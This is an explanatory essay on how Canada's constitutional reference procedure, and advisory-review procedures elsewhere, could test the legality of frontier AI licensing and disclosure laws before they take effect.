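# Advisory court opinions before enactment as a way to test frontier AI rules

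## How Canada's reference procedure works

A reference is a Canadian proceeding in which a government puts legal questions to an appeal court without a lawsuit. The judges hear argument much as they would in an ordinary appeal, then give an advisory opinion. The opinion is not formally binding, but Canadian governments have almost always followed it. Governments use the procedure mostly to learn whether a law is constitutional, and they can ask while the law is still a draft. A cabinet unsure about its bill can therefore get the Supreme Court of Canada's opinion before Parliament votes and before any company spends money on compliance.

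A government could use the same procedure on a frontier AI rule, meaning a law or regulation aimed at developers of the most capable AI models. For example, it could use the procedure on a hypothetical federal bill that requires a licence before the release of any model above a set capability threshold.

AI developers and regulators use "pre-deployment" for checks on a model before release, such as tests for dangerous abilities. Here it also describes checks on a law before it takes effect. The example bill involves both, since the licence is a check on the model, while in a reference judges would examine the bill rather than any model.

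### What the judges measure a law against

Canada's constitution divides lawmaking authority between the federal Parliament and the provinces, an arrangement called the division of powers. Section 91 of the Constitution Act, 1867 lists Parliament's subjects and section 92 lists those of the provinces. The lists overlap considerably, as *Leading Cases in Canadian Constitutional Law* (Lefroy, 1914) explained to students. Parliament has trade and commerce, banking, criminal law and any matter the Act does not give to the provinces. The provinces have "property and civil rights", a phrase broad enough to cover almost any business. Courts read the two lists together, and when valid federal and provincial laws conflict, the federal law prevails. A law on a subject that belongs to the other level of government is invalid, whatever its merits.

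A law can come from the right legislature and still infringe a right in the Canadian Charter of Rights and Freedoms, the constitutional bill of rights of 1982. Section 33 of the Charter, the notwithstanding clause, lets a legislature keep a law in force despite certain Charter rights, but it has no effect on the division of powers. Parliament could therefore still lawfully enact the example bill if the Court found that it violated one of those rights, but not if the Court found that licensing AI models was a provincial matter.

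### Section 53

Section 53 of Justice Canada's *Supreme Court Act* (1985) lets the Governor in Council, in practice the federal cabinet, refer questions to the Supreme Court. The cabinet may refer important questions of law or fact about the constitutionality of any federal or provincial legislation. It may also ask about the powers of Parliament or a provincial legislature, whether or not anyone has used the power in question or proposes to. It can therefore ask about a draft bill, or even an idea for one. A further subsection covers any other matter the cabinet sees fit to refer. The Act deems every such question important, so the judges cannot refuse one as trivial.

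The Court must hear the reference, answer each question and give reasons for each answer. Judges who disagree with the majority must also give their reasons. The Court then certifies its opinion to the cabinet for the Governor's information. Although the Court has a duty to answer, it occasionally declines a question.

The minister of Justice proposes a reference and the cabinet approves it (Feldman 2015, *Parliament and Supreme Court of Canada Reference Cases*). Members of Parliament have no formal role. The cabinet can refer a law before the bill reaches Parliament, during debate or after enactment. In 2003 it sent the Supreme Court a draft law on same-sex marriage with several questions, some about the division of powers and some about the Charter. In 2010 it attached a draft national securities statute to its order and asked only whether the draft was within Parliament's authority. The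 Court answered that, as drafted, it was not.

Parliament can also write a reference into a statute. In 1941 it amended a war tax law but provided that two sections would not take effect until the Court had ruled on one of them. The Court found that section unconstitutional. A legislature that wanted to enact a frontier AI rule quickly but feared a legal defect could do the same.

Only governments can start a reference, so an AI company could not. McDaniel (2012) notes in *The Reference Procedure* that private parties must go through the ordinary courts, which have loosened their rules on who may sue partly to make up for this. A company could still be heard in a reference, because section 53 lets the Court order notice to anyone with an interest, and those people then have a right to speak. The Court may also ask a lawyer to argue, at public expense, for an interest that has no counsel.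 If a question concerns a province's statute, or the province has a special interest in it, the provincial attorney general must get notice.

Justice Canada's *Rules of the Supreme Court of Canada*, as they stood after a 2016 amendment, set the timetable. The cabinet files a notice of reference with its order attached, and has one week to serve it on the provinces and territories. A province with a special interest then has four weeks to join. The federal government must file its written argument and evidence within twelve weeks of the notice, and outsiders who want to take part have four more weeks to apply. A province that has joined gets twenty weeks to file its own argument. A province that uses all the time allowed will therefore file about twenty-five weeks after the notice, so the judges may wait close to half a year for the full written case.

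Unlike an ordinary case, a reference has no rival litigants and no specific set of facts that gave rise to a dispute between them, as Rubin noted in *The Nature, Use and Effect of Reference Cases in Canadian Constitutional Law* (1960). The judges do hear opposing arguments, but no one has been fined or refused anything. This is abstract review, in which a court judges a law on its text and general evidence, whereas in concrete review it judges the law while deciding a real dispute between parties. On the example bill, the Court would have the licensing provisions and evidence about AI models in general, but not a developer whose application the regulator had rejected, with the file showing why.

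### References from the provinces

Every province has a statute that lets its cabinet refer questions, usually to the provincial court of appeal. Ontario's cabinet may ask "any question", while New Brunswick's must ask an important one, though it has wide discretion to decide what is important. A province cannot send a question straight to the Supreme Court, but once its own court has answered, either side can appeal there without needing permission.

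A province may ask about federal law as well as its own. Saskatchewan, Ontario and Alberta each did so over the federal carbon tax, and all three cases went on to the Supreme Court. *What We've Got Here Is Failure to Cooperate* (Puddister, 2021) treats them as typical of provinces, which use the power to resist Ottawa. So even if the federal cabinet chose not to refer the example bill, any province that disliked federal licensing could put the question to its own courts, in its own words.

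McDaniel adds that questions arising in the proceedings of a federal board, commission or tribunal can go to the Federal Court, a smaller route that could matter to a future AI regulator.

### How the power began and why it survived

Parliament created the Supreme Court in 1875 and in the same Act let the cabinet refer any matter to it. The wording came from a British statute of 1833 that let the Crown consult the Judicial Committee of the Privy Council, the London body that was Canada's final court of appeal until 1949. The federal government intended to use references to support disallowance, its power to annul provincial statutes. An opinion that a province had exceeded its powers would help justify annulling the statute.

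The early opinions gave little explanation. In 1876 the Senate asked whether a bill to incorporate a Catholic teaching order was within Parliament's power to pass. The judges replied within days that it was not, without hearing counsel or giving reasons.

The lack of reasons was a serious problem in the case of the McCarthy Act, a federal liquor-licensing law of 1883. Parliament admitted in an amending statute that doubts had arisen about its power to pass the law. By Feldman's account, it held off prosecutions for certain offences until the courts had ruled, authorised a special reference and let the provinces join as parties. In 1885 the Supreme Court found the law invalid and gave no reasons. Parliament suspended the Act while the question went to the Privy Council, and repealed it after the Privy Council agreed with the Court. A cautious government might plan a similar sequence for the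 example bill today, but a ruling without reasons would be nearly useless to anyone who wanted to redraft the bill.

Prime Minister John A. Macdonald's government, unhappy with the result, changed the procedure in 1891 to require the Court to give reasons and to let provinces and other interested parties be notified and heard. Rubin traces the reform to a resolution that the parliamentarian Edward Blake had moved the year before. Blake argued that a federal cabinet that annulled a provincial law for exceeding provincial powers was judging its own case, and that a neutral court would be trusted more. Macdonald had worried about handing ministers' responsibility to judges, but he accepted the idea because the opinions would not bind the cabinet, which would still have to answer for its decision.

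The 1891 amendment therefore labelled the opinions "advisory only". But Sir John Thompson, the Justice minister who added the label, did not expect it to make much difference. He told the Commons in the same debate that it would be practically impossible to annul a provincial Act after the highest court had upheld it.

Manitoba, Nova Scotia and Ontario passed their own reference statutes in 1890, largely to defend their autonomy against Macdonald's government, and the other provinces followed between 1891 and 1953. A 1922 amendment gave provincial governments the right to appeal from their own courts' opinions to the Supreme Court. Parliament had already spelled out the Supreme Court's duty to answer every question referred to it in a 1906 amendment. According to *Responsible government in the Dominions*, the 1906 amendment also made clear that this duty applied whether or not a legislature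 had yet acted. Cabinets now rely on this when they refer draft laws to the court.

The procedure's legality remained in doubt. In 1910 the federal cabinet referred ten questions that touched on provincial jurisdiction, and six provinces argued that the Court should not answer them because advising governments is not a court's job. The Supreme Court upheld the power by four votes to two, and in May 1912 the Privy Council agreed. The Privy Council reasoned, roughly, that the constitution did not clearly separate judicial from executive functions, so nothing in it stopped Parliament from giving a court an advisory task. It added that eminent judges had heard references for decades without raising any concern, and that the answers were "only advisory", with no more effect than the opinions of the law officers, the government's own legal advisers.

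The Privy Council upheld the power in part because the opinions do not bind. A government proposal to make reference opinions binding, to give AI developers more certainty, would weaken one of the arguments for upholding the procedure. Parliament dropped the words "advisory only" from the Act in 1956, but Rubin is clear that the repeal did not change the character of the opinions.

The Supreme Court of Canada again considered whether it could give advisory opinions in *Reference re Secession of Quebec* (1998). An amicus curiae, a lawyer who assists the court without being a party, argued that the power required an express constitutional grant, which did not exist. The Court disagreed, holding that the Canadian constitution does not require a strict separation of powers. United States federal courts refuse to give such opinions because the US constitution limits them to actual cases and controversies.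 The Canadian court also accepted that a reference may involve hypothetical questions, and gave the constitutionality of proposed legislation as an example of a question it would never consider in ordinary litigation.

### How often governments ask

Puddister counts 216 references that appellate courts decided from 1875 to 1 June 2020. The federal government began 89 of them and the provinces 127. Provincial references that merge on appeal count as one, so the three carbon tax cases would be a single entry.

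Of the total, 105 references date from 1949 or later, and provinces began 84 of those while Ottawa began 21. By subtraction, the federal cabinet began 68 of the 111 references before 1949. Ottawa created the procedure to monitor the provinces, but the provinces have become its main users. Since 1949 provinces have challenged federal legislation by reference 26 times, while Ottawa has referred provincial legislation four times, most recently over Quebec's sales tax in the early 1990s.

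The closest precedents for the example bill are the references in which the federal cabinet asked about federal legislation. Puddister finds twelve since 1949, about one every six years, which is a small base for predictions about a new kind of rule.

*References, Law, and Political Decision-Making* (Macfarlane, 2020) reports that Puddister's book on the subject found that courts invalidate legislation in over a third of reference decisions, roughly the rate in ordinary constitutional cases. Judges therefore do not seem to be more lenient when a government asks for their opinion. The figure is still a poor guide to the example bill's chances, because it combines governments testing their own drafts with provinces challenging federal legislation, and because governments choose what to refer. Puddister concluded from interviews that governments sometimes refer a question to pass a politically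 difficult decision to the courts or to put a dispute on hold, so the laws referred are not a random sample of doubtful ones.

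## Legal doubts about frontier AI rules that a court could settle early

Referring an AI bill to a court is worthwhile only if the objection to it is legal, meaning that the legislature may lack the power to pass the bill or the bill may infringe a right. Most objections are about whether the bill is wise, and judges have no special competence to decide that. Competent lawyers should also disagree about whether the legal objection is right. If they all expect the bill to fail in court, the cabinet can redraft it without a reference, and if they all expect it to survive, months of written argument achieve little.

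The doubt must also threaten a large part of the law. A doubt about a reporting deadline can wait for a lawsuit, because a court can strike out the deadline and leave the rest of the law standing. But if Parliament turns out to have no power to license AI models at all, the work of setting up and staffing a regulator would be wasted, along with the compliance work that companies have already paid for. Finally, judges must be able to resolve the doubt without a real dispute, which rules out many doubts about AI rules.

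### The laws and bills of late 2026

The frontier AI laws passed so far in North America come from US states and mostly require disclosure. Governor Gavin Newsom signed California's SB 53 on September 29, 2025, and it took effect on January 1, 2026. It requires developers of large models to publish a framework explaining how they manage risk, be more open about how they assess catastrophic risks, and report certain safety incidents, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025). Ziosi's *Trust but Verify* (2026) describes the bargain behind the law, in which companies design their own precautions and disclose the evidence for them, and public bodies get the means to check. New York and Illinois have since enacted similar laws, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

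Illinois went further by requiring audits in SB 315, which Governor JB Pritzker signed on July 6, 2026. Greenberg Traurig's *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026) says the law takes effect on January 1, 2027, but many of its duties begin only in 2028. Shortly before the signing, the law firm Akerman estimated that the main duties would apply to perhaps a dozen companies, those with annual revenue above $500 million that train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Each must hire an independent auditor every year, show the auditor unredacted documents and publish a summary of the findings. It must report a critical safety incident within 72 hours, or 24 if people are in imminent danger. Penalties reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The law does not require state approval before a company releases a model.

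None of the three main AI proposals in the US Congress is law. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) found that all three would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department, create a system for evaluating advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws.

Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, which Targeted News Service lists as introduced on December 3, 2026, would create a licensing regime under which a company could not release a model without official permission. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act is the mildest of the three and sets no binding federal safety standards. Its July 2026 version, since revised, covered any model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations and put the biggest spenders in higher tiers, according to the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026).

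The SAFE AI Act is the toughest of the proposals and the least finished. Congresswoman Sara Jacobs's office announced an outline in *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), and a discussion draft followed two weeks later. Under the draft, government evaluators would work inside AI companies and test models before both internal and public use. The Commerce Secretary could block a release, and the regulator could limit how fast a developer's models gain capabilities. Emergency powers to halt a model would take effect almost immediately, but most other measures would take effect after eighteen months. The current Congress ends in early January 2027, so sponsors will have to reintroduce any bill that has not passed by then.

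The White House has meanwhile acted without Congress. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported in June that President Trump had signed an order setting up voluntary federal reviews of new frontier models. By December, Hashim and colleagues described the administration's practice as, in effect, approval before release. A White House task force had also given developers until December 31 to hire outside safety auditors.

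### Doubts in US law

US federal courts don't give advisory opinions, but American lawyers have analyzed the legal objections to frontier AI rules in some detail, and a Canadian court would face versions of several of them.

A licence to release a model may be a prior restraint, a rule that stops speech before it happens. US courts are very suspicious of such rules, but the objection works only if a model counts as speech under the First Amendment. The nearest precedent is the 1990s case of Daniel Bernstein, who wrote an encryption program called Snuffle and needed an export licence to publish it. A federal trial court agreed with Bernstein that software can be speech. The appeal court ruled more narrowly and did not extend protection to object code, the machine-readable version of a program that people do not ordinarily read. The appeal ruling does not bind later courts, so the question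 is still open.

Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, conclude that the First Amendment probably protects the algorithms behind a model but not its weights, the learned numbers that make it work. Even if some protection applies, they expect courts to permit licensing if applicants have procedural safeguards. They are less confident that courts would uphold a rule classifying AI research as secret, because the government would have to show that publication posed a direct, immediate and irreparable threat to public safety. A legislature that followed their advice would require a licence to release weights but not to publish research papers. The advice is tentative, and when the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which hosted the project, published the abstract of Mark's *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025), it called the analysis a starting point and said the subject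 lay outside its team's expertise.

Disclosure laws raise the worry that the state is forcing companies to speak. US courts are lenient when a business must state plain facts and much stricter when it must take a position on a contested subject. The law firm Akerman thinks the Illinois law requires only plain facts, because a company only has to describe its own safety procedures, audit results and incidents. The firm contrasts this with a California law that made social media companies reveal their opinions on matters such as hate speech, which a federal appeals court found problematic.

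Agency authority is a bigger obstacle for the White House than for Congress. Under the major questions doctrine, an agency needs clear authorisation from Congress before it decides a matter of great economic or political importance. Mark and Scher infer that Congress would have to pass new legislation before any agency could license models. The voluntary reviews of June 2026 avoid the problem as long as companies really are free to refuse. Compulsory reviews would face it, and so would an enforceable deadline for hiring auditors. If Congress passed the MONITOR Act, the doubt about licensing itself would largely disappear, though it could return whenever the regulator used its powers on something the Act did not mention.

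A law can also fail because it is too vague to give people fair notice of what it forbids or to stop officials from enforcing it as they please. A threshold of 10²⁶ operations is fairly safe from that challenge because a developer can count operations. The definitions of harm are looser. Illinois defines a catastrophic risk partly by a threshold of more than 50 people dead or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. The July text in *The FRONTIER Act* (2026), from the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan, had the same figures. But the law firm Akerman notes that Illinois left "materially contribute", "expert-level assistance" and "meaningful human oversight" undefined. It is also unclear whether the part about killings covers a model that only helps a human killer. Akerman still expects a vagueness challenge to be difficult because courts tolerate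 more vagueness in civil regulation than in criminal law.

Mark and Scher advise lawmakers to state what a developer is entitled to and from what moment, because the constitutional right to a fair process protects people who already have an entitlement to lose. Otherwise, if the regulator blocked a finished model, the developer could argue that its entitlement began when it started training, and the regulator could reply that the developer never had one.

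Some policymakers would give much of the work to an industry-funded standards body modelled on FINRA, the private organisation that oversees US securities brokers under a federal agency's supervision. Morgan (2026), in *One Problem with a FINRA-Like Regulator for Frontier AI*, argues that FINRA is unconstitutional because its staff enforce federal law without having been appointed as the Constitution requires. Morgan is a lawyer at the Washington Legal Foundation, an advocacy group that has made the same argument in court, so the paper presents one side's case. The US Supreme Court has accepted private bodies that stay under an agency's control. In *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025), it let a private non-profit help run a telephone subsidy fund because the agency kept the final say, though that case concerned delegation rather than appointments. The MONITOR and FRONTIER bills rely on independent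 organisations to verify models, and Morgan's argument applies less strongly to an organisation that only tests and reports than to one that writes and enforces rules. Under the SAFE AI Act, the government would do the testing itself.

State laws can also be challenged for burdening trade between states, which US courts sometimes forbid even where Congress has not legislated. In the leading recent case, in 2023, the Supreme Court rejected pork producers' challenge to a California law that banned the sale of pork from animals bred in cramped stalls, wherever the farm was. The producers said that compliance would raise their costs by 9.2%. Six justices kept an older test under which a state law is invalid if its burden on commerce clearly outweighs its local benefits, but producers can no longer win on compliance costs alone.

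Arnold & Porter's *Restrictions under the Dormant Commerce Clause on State Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a memo for an industry group, applies the pork case to AI. The firm thinks states have a fairly strong legal position when they regulate AI that companies develop, deploy or sell within their borders, and a weaker one when they regulate development elsewhere. A legal challenge would be strongest if the developer could neither leave the state's market nor make a separate version for it. Akerman thinks Illinois is safe on this point, partly because the few companies affected presumably have safety policies already. Both assessments depend on facts about how AI companies operate, which a state could collect before its law took effect.

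A federal statute might instead override state AI laws directly. The House draft that Roll Call described in June would have overridden state laws on AI development for three years. Such proposals often spare "generally applicable" laws, but the Institute for Law & AI's *AI Preemption and "Generally Applicable" Laws* reports very little agreement among experts about what the phrase means for AI. If Congress enacts such an exception, the institute expects extensive litigation and different answers from different courts. A court with the power to give advisory opinions could define the phrase while the statute was still a draft.

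### Where Canada stands

Canada has no comparable law on frontier models. Parliament's last attempt at a general AI statute, the Artificial Intelligence and Data Act, died when the parliamentary session ended in January 2025. In June 2026 the Standing Senate Committee on Social Affairs, Science and Technology urged the government to produce a comprehensive legal framework, with risk-based testing before deployment and an independent regulator to enforce it. Such a law would have a similar purpose to the example bill, and its drafters would have to decide which constitutional power supports it.

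The digital bills before Parliament that autumn dealt with related subjects. Bill C-34 would regulate certain online services, including chatbots, and restrict social media for people under 16, while Bill C-36 concerns privacy. CBA National's *What's on the order paper this fall sitting?* (2026) quoted the lawyer David Fraser, who expects a Canadian court to reject the social media ban but doubts this will discourage the government. The Liberals hold a working majority in the House of Commons and passed many bills before the summer, so a frontier AI bill could move quickly if the cabinet wanted one.

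### Could Parliament license AI models?

A Canadian court first decides what a law is mainly about (its "pith and substance") and then which legislature has power over that subject. Ottawa would probably defend the example bill under the trade power, the criminal law power and the doctrine of national concern, any one of which would be enough.

One of the trade power's two branches covers trade that crosses a provincial or national border. Most frontier developers are outside Canada, so a rule confined to models that foreign companies offer to Canadians could plausibly fall under this branch. The example bill is wider, since it would also apply to a Canadian company that released a model only to customers in its own province.

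The other branch covers trade affecting the whole country, and courts apply five indicators from *General Motors v. City National Leasing* (1989). They ask whether the law is part of a general regulatory scheme, whether an agency supervises the scheme, whether it concerns trade as a whole instead of a single industry, whether the provinces would be constitutionally unable to pass it, even together, and whether one province's absence would jeopardise it elsewhere. The example bill has a scheme and an agency, but a licence for AI developers looks much like regulation of one industry. The draft securities statute that Ottawa referred in 2010 failed for a similar reason, because the Court found that it reached into the day-to-day regulation of the securities business, a provincial matter. In 2018 the Court accepted a narrower federal draft about risks to the financial system as a whole. An AI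 bill would be legally safer if it covered only dangers that could spread across the country.

Parliament can use its criminal law power to prohibit an activity except under licence, as long as the law has a prohibition, a penalty and a criminal law purpose such as public safety or health. In 2000, on a reference from Alberta, the Supreme Court unanimously upheld a federal law that made gun owners obtain licences and register their guns. The judges reasoned that guns are dangerous, that the law aimed at public safety, and that it put real limits on the officials who granted licences. Ten years later the Court considered the *Assisted Human Reproduction Act* on a reference from Quebec, and split four, four and one. It upheld several outright prohibitions but found most of the provisions on licensing fertility treatment and research unconstitutional, because five judges saw them as regulation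 of medicine, which belongs to the provinces.

A model that can help someone make a biological weapon is easier to compare with a gun than with a fertility clinic. But frontier models are also ordinary commercial products, and if the regulator could refuse a licence over accuracy, bias or effects on jobs, the clinic would be the closer comparison. The federal government would need credible evidence that the models are dangerous, but it would not have to wait for them to cause harm. In 2020 the Court upheld, by five to four, a federal ban on forcing people to take genetic tests, and three of the five judges in the majority said that a reasoned apprehension of harm was enough.

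National concern is a doctrine under Parliament's general power to make laws for the "peace, order and good government" of Canada. It gives Parliament permanent authority over a subject, so judges use it sparingly. The leading case is the Supreme Court's 2021 greenhouse gas reference, which decided the appeals from the three provincial carbon tax references.

Those provincial opinions conflicted, largely because the judges described the Act differently. Saskatchewan's court upheld it by three to two and Ontario's by four to one, and both majorities saw it as a law about minimum national standards. Alberta's court found it invalid by four to one. The main opinion there described the Act as regulation of greenhouse gas emissions, a subject broad enough to let the federal government regulate much of a province's economy. Overall, the fifteen provincial judges divided eight to seven in favour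 of the Act, which was strong evidence that the legal doubt was genuine. The Supreme Court upheld the Act by six to three, after defining its subject narrowly as minimum national standards for how stringently provinces price emissions.

The majority set out a three-step test. First, the federal government must show, with evidence, that the subject is of sufficient concern to the country as a whole. Second, the subject must be specific and different in kind from provincial matters, and the provinces must be unable to deal with it. They count as unable only if they could not constitutionally pass such a law even together, one province's absence would endanger the scheme, and that province's failure to act would have grave consequences outside its borders. Third, the court weighs the intrusion on provincial autonomy against the harm to other interests if Parliament could not act.

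"Artificial intelligence" would fail as a subject of federal jurisdiction, since AI affects hospitals, schools, hiring and much else that provinces govern. "Preventing the release of models capable of mass harm" has a better chance. Once a company publishes a model's weights in one province, people everywhere can copy them, so a single permissive province could defeat the efforts of the rest. The provinces could reply that the few frontier developers all want national markets, so one large province could protect everyone by setting strict conditions of sale. The laws that California, New York and Illinois each passed alone offer some support for this argument, but they mainly require disclosure, and a developer that complies with them can still publish a dangerous model.

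The example bill looks weaker than the carbon statute on the final step. The carbon statute let provinces run their own pricing systems and applied the federal one only where a province's fell short, but a federal licence leaves them no equivalent choice. Drafters could bring the bill closer to the 2021 precedent by exempting any developer that holds a provincial licence with conditions at least as strict.

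Justice Suzanne Côté, dissenting in part, accepted the majority's test but found the Act invalid as written because it gave the cabinet too much freedom to change its reach by regulation. Frontier models change every few months, so drafters of AI rules will be tempted to leave the capability threshold entirely to the cabinet, which would invite the same objection.

Even if Parliament has the power to pass the bill, the bill must respect freedom of expression under section 2(b) of the Charter. Canadian courts treat almost any non-violent activity that conveys meaning as expression, and companies can rely on the right. A research paper would certainly qualify, and source code probably would. Model weights are harder to classify, for much the same reason that object code was in Bernstein's case.

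If the licence limits expression, the government can still justify it under section 1 of the Charter, which permits reasonable limits on rights. It has to show that the rule serves an important objective, is rationally connected to that objective, interferes with the right no more than is reasonably necessary, and has benefits in proportion to its harm. Governments often lose on necessity, usually for lack of evidence. In 1995 the Court struck down a federal ban on tobacco advertising partly because the government had not shown that a partial ban would have worked less well. An AI developer could make the same argument by pointing to Illinois, and Ottawa would have to explain why audits and disclosure are not enough.

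### Which doubts suit a reference

Legal doubts about frontier AI rules differ in what a court would need to know to resolve them. Some are purely legal, and judges can resolve them from the bill, the constitution and earlier cases. Others depend on general facts, not on any one company's conduct. The rest depend on how a regulator uses its new powers.

| Doubt | What the answer depends on | Group |
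|---|---|---|
| Can an agency require licences without a new Act of Congress? | Wording of existing statutes | Pure law |
| Can a private body write and enforce AI standards? | Constitutional text and precedent | Pure law |
| What does "generally applicable" mean? | Wording and purpose of the statute | Pure law |
| Does a state law burden interstate commerce too heavily? | Costs, and whether developers can separate markets | General facts |
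| Are the provinces unable to control dangerous models? | How models spread and who can stop them | General facts |
| Would a milder rule protect the public as well? | Evidence on audits, disclosure and testing | General facts |
| Did the regulator treat an applicant fairly? | The applicant's file | Regulator's conduct |
| Was an order to halt a model justified? | What officials knew about that model at the time | Regulator's conduct |

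Abstract review works well for questions of pure law, since judges can answer them as soon as the text exists. It can also handle general facts, because governments and other participants can file expert reports. In the carbon tax references, the judges could decide whether one province's inaction would harm the others without a particular company's tax bill before them. The main risk is that the facts change. For example, an opinion that relied on the difficulty of recalling published model weights would lose some of its force if developers found a way to recall them.

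A court giving an advisory opinion on a draft law cannot assess how a regulator applies it, because the regulator has not applied it yet. In a case the Supreme Court of Canada decided in 2000, Little Sisters, a Vancouver bookshop, proved that customs officers had discriminated against it by repeatedly holding up gay and lesbian books at the border. The Court upheld nearly all of the legislation and found fault with how officers had applied it. Proving the discrimination took a long trial with evidence about particular shipments, which judges reviewing the statute before it took effect would not have had.

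An AI regulator could similarly misuse a valid licensing power by delaying one company's application for months or refusing another's without a proper explanation. Canadian courts generally presume that officials will use their discretion constitutionally, so an opinion upholding the example bill would not establish that any later refusal was lawful. The majority in the greenhouse gas reference answered Côté's objection partly on this basis, noting that companies and provinces could still ask a court to review how the cabinet used its powers.

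A reference can settle only part of some doubts. Judges could decide in advance whether "materially contribute" gives developers enough guidance, because that depends on the text, but they could not decide whether a certain model materially contributed to a certain attack until the attack had happened. Drafters can influence how much a reference settles. If the bill itself sets the criteria for a licence, a deadline for the decision and a right of appeal, judges can examine that procedure in advance. If it leaves these to the regulator, they can rule on little more than whether the regulator may exist.

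## Which courts and councils may review a law before it takes effect

Canada's cabinets have the most freedom to seek an advisory ruling on an AI law, because they can refer a draft, a bill or an enacted law to the courts whenever they choose. *Unraveling Reference Questions* (Puddister, 2013) treats Canada as an anomaly among common law countries, whose legal systems grew out of England's. Courts in the United States, Australia and New Zealand refuse such requests, and British courts stopped answering them in the eighteenth century. Britain has had some exceptions since 1998. For example, its law officers can send a bill of the Scottish Parliament to the UK Supreme Court before it becomes law. Review before enactment is routine in continental Europe.

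### Eight procedures compared

| Body | Who may ask | Stage | Does the answer bind? | Can someone challenge the law later? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Canada: Supreme Court and provincial appeal courts | Federal or provincial cabinet | Any, including a draft | No | Yes |
| France: Constitutional Council | President, prime minister, head of either house, 60 deputies or 60 senators | After final passage, before promulgation | Yes | Yes, on rights grounds, but for a provision already upheld only if circumstances have changed |
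| Ireland: Supreme Court, Article 26 | President, after consulting an advisory Council of State | After both houses pass the bill, before signature | Yes | No, if the Court upheld the bill |
| India: Supreme Court, Article 143 | President, on the cabinet's advice | Any | No | Yes |
| EU: Court of Justice | A member state, the Parliament, the Council or the Commission | Before the EU concludes a treaty | Yes, if the answer is negative | Yes, through the EU decision approving the treaty |
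| About ten US states: top court | Governor or legislature, depending on the state | Usually while a bill is pending | Usually not | Yes |
| Sweden: Council on Legislation | Government or a parliamentary committee | Draft law | No | Yes, in an ordinary case |
| Netherlands: Council of State | Government, or the lower house for its members' own bills | Draft law | No | Only for breach of a treaty or EU law |

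In Canada, the federal cabinet can choose whether to ask the courts if its AI bill is constitutional, but a province may ask even if the cabinet does not. In France, sixty of the 577 deputies can bring a law before the Constitutional Council, so ministers have less control over whether it is reviewed. Puddister notes a similar difference between Canada and Germany, where parties outside government have gained influence by taking laws to the constitutional court. In Ireland, the president decides whether to seek review, and presidents have done so fewer than twenty times since 1937.

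Dutch ministers must consult the Council of State on every bill, so a request for its advice doesn't show outsiders whether ministers doubt their own proposal. In Canada, a reference, in which the government asks a court for an advisory opinion, is rare enough for AI companies and their investors to take it as a sign that the government's lawyers are worried.

The stage at which a bill is reviewed determines how much work a negative answer undoes. Swedish and Dutch ministers get their advice before a bill reaches parliament, when redrafting is easy. French and Irish judges rule after the legislature has finished. If the French council strikes out one clause, the president can usually promulgate the rest, but the Irish president cannot sign any of the bill if the Supreme Court finds one provision unconstitutional. An Irish government with a long AI bill would therefore have good reason to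 put any constitutionally doubtful licensing provisions in a separate bill.

If the Irish Supreme Court upholds a bill, no court may ever question the validity of the resulting law. In 1996 an official review group recommended deleting that rule, but it is still in the constitution. AI companies might welcome the certainty at first, but judges could uphold a licensing rule on evidence about one generation of models, and nobody could reopen the question when that evidence was out of date. The French rule suits a fast-moving technology better because it allows a new challenge when circumstances change.

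India's procedure is the closest to Canada's. The president may refer any question of law or fact of public importance to the Supreme Court, and in 1978 referred a bill to create special courts before Parliament had passed it. Unlike Canadian judges, the Indian judges have an express power to decline to answer. In 1994 they declined to say whether a Hindu temple had once stood on the site of a mosque at Ayodhya. An Indian cabinet could put an equivalent of the example bill to the court, but would have to frame the question as one that judges can properly answer.

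The EU procedure covers only international agreements, so the Court of Justice could not have given an opinion on the EU's AI Act while it was a draft. The court could give one on a frontier AI treaty that the EU planned to join. A negative opinion would stop the EU from joining unless the negotiators changed the treaty or the member states changed the EU's founding treaties.

According to Law & Liberty's *Debating Advisory Capacity for Courts*, the top courts of nineteen US states have given advisory opinions at some time, and those of ten or eleven still do. In Massachusetts, the governor or either house of the legislature can request one. Michigan allows requests only about a law's constitutionality, and only between its enactment and its effective date. California, New York and Illinois, the states with frontier AI laws, do not offer the procedure. A Massachusetts legislator who wanted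 to copy the Illinois audit requirement could propose asking the justices about it first, although federal courts could disagree with the justices' reading of the First Amendment.

### AI-related laws that went through early review

Article 10 of France's law on the 2024 Paris Olympics set up an experiment in AI surveillance. Software would analyse images from fixed cameras and drones, then alert police, firefighters or transport security staff to certain events, which the government would list later by decree. The measure went through two reviews, including one by the Conseil d'État, which advises the French government on its bills and is separate from the Constitutional Council. In its December 2022 opinion, the Conseil d'État noted that the measure was new to France, according to an opposition amendment published by the Assemblée nationale.

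Parliament completed the law on 12 April 2023. Five days later more than sixty deputies referred it to the Constitutional Council, according to its *Commentaire, Décision n° 2023-850 DC du 17 mai 2023* (2023). They objected that the experiment would continue for months after the Games, that Parliament had not defined the events the software was meant to detect, and that detecting some of them would require processing biometric data, which the law prohibited. Outsiders could also send in their views, and the Council's *Liste des contributions extérieures* (2023) includes a submission from the Canadian Civil Liberties Association.

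The Conseil constitutionnel's *Décision n° 2023-850 DC du 17 mai 2023* (2023) upheld Article 10 with one condition. The judges reasoned that the software would greatly increase what officials could learn from camera images, though it would not change how the images were collected. The law therefore needed special safeguards, and the judges were satisfied with those Parliament had written. Officials could use the software only at events with a particular risk of terrorism or serious harm to people. A prefect, the state's local representative, had to authorise each use with written reasons, for no more than a month at a time, and a court could suspend the authorisation. The law prohibited facial recognition and did not let the software alone decide anything about an individual.

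The condition concerned the word "may" in a provision under which a prefect "may" end an authorisation once the reasons for it have disappeared. The Council ruled that the prefect must end it immediately. This kind of condition, which French lawyers call a reservation of interpretation, lets the Council correct a provision without sending the law back to Parliament. Judges could treat the example bill the same way if, say, it provided that the regulator "may" restore a suspended licence after the developer had fixed the problem.

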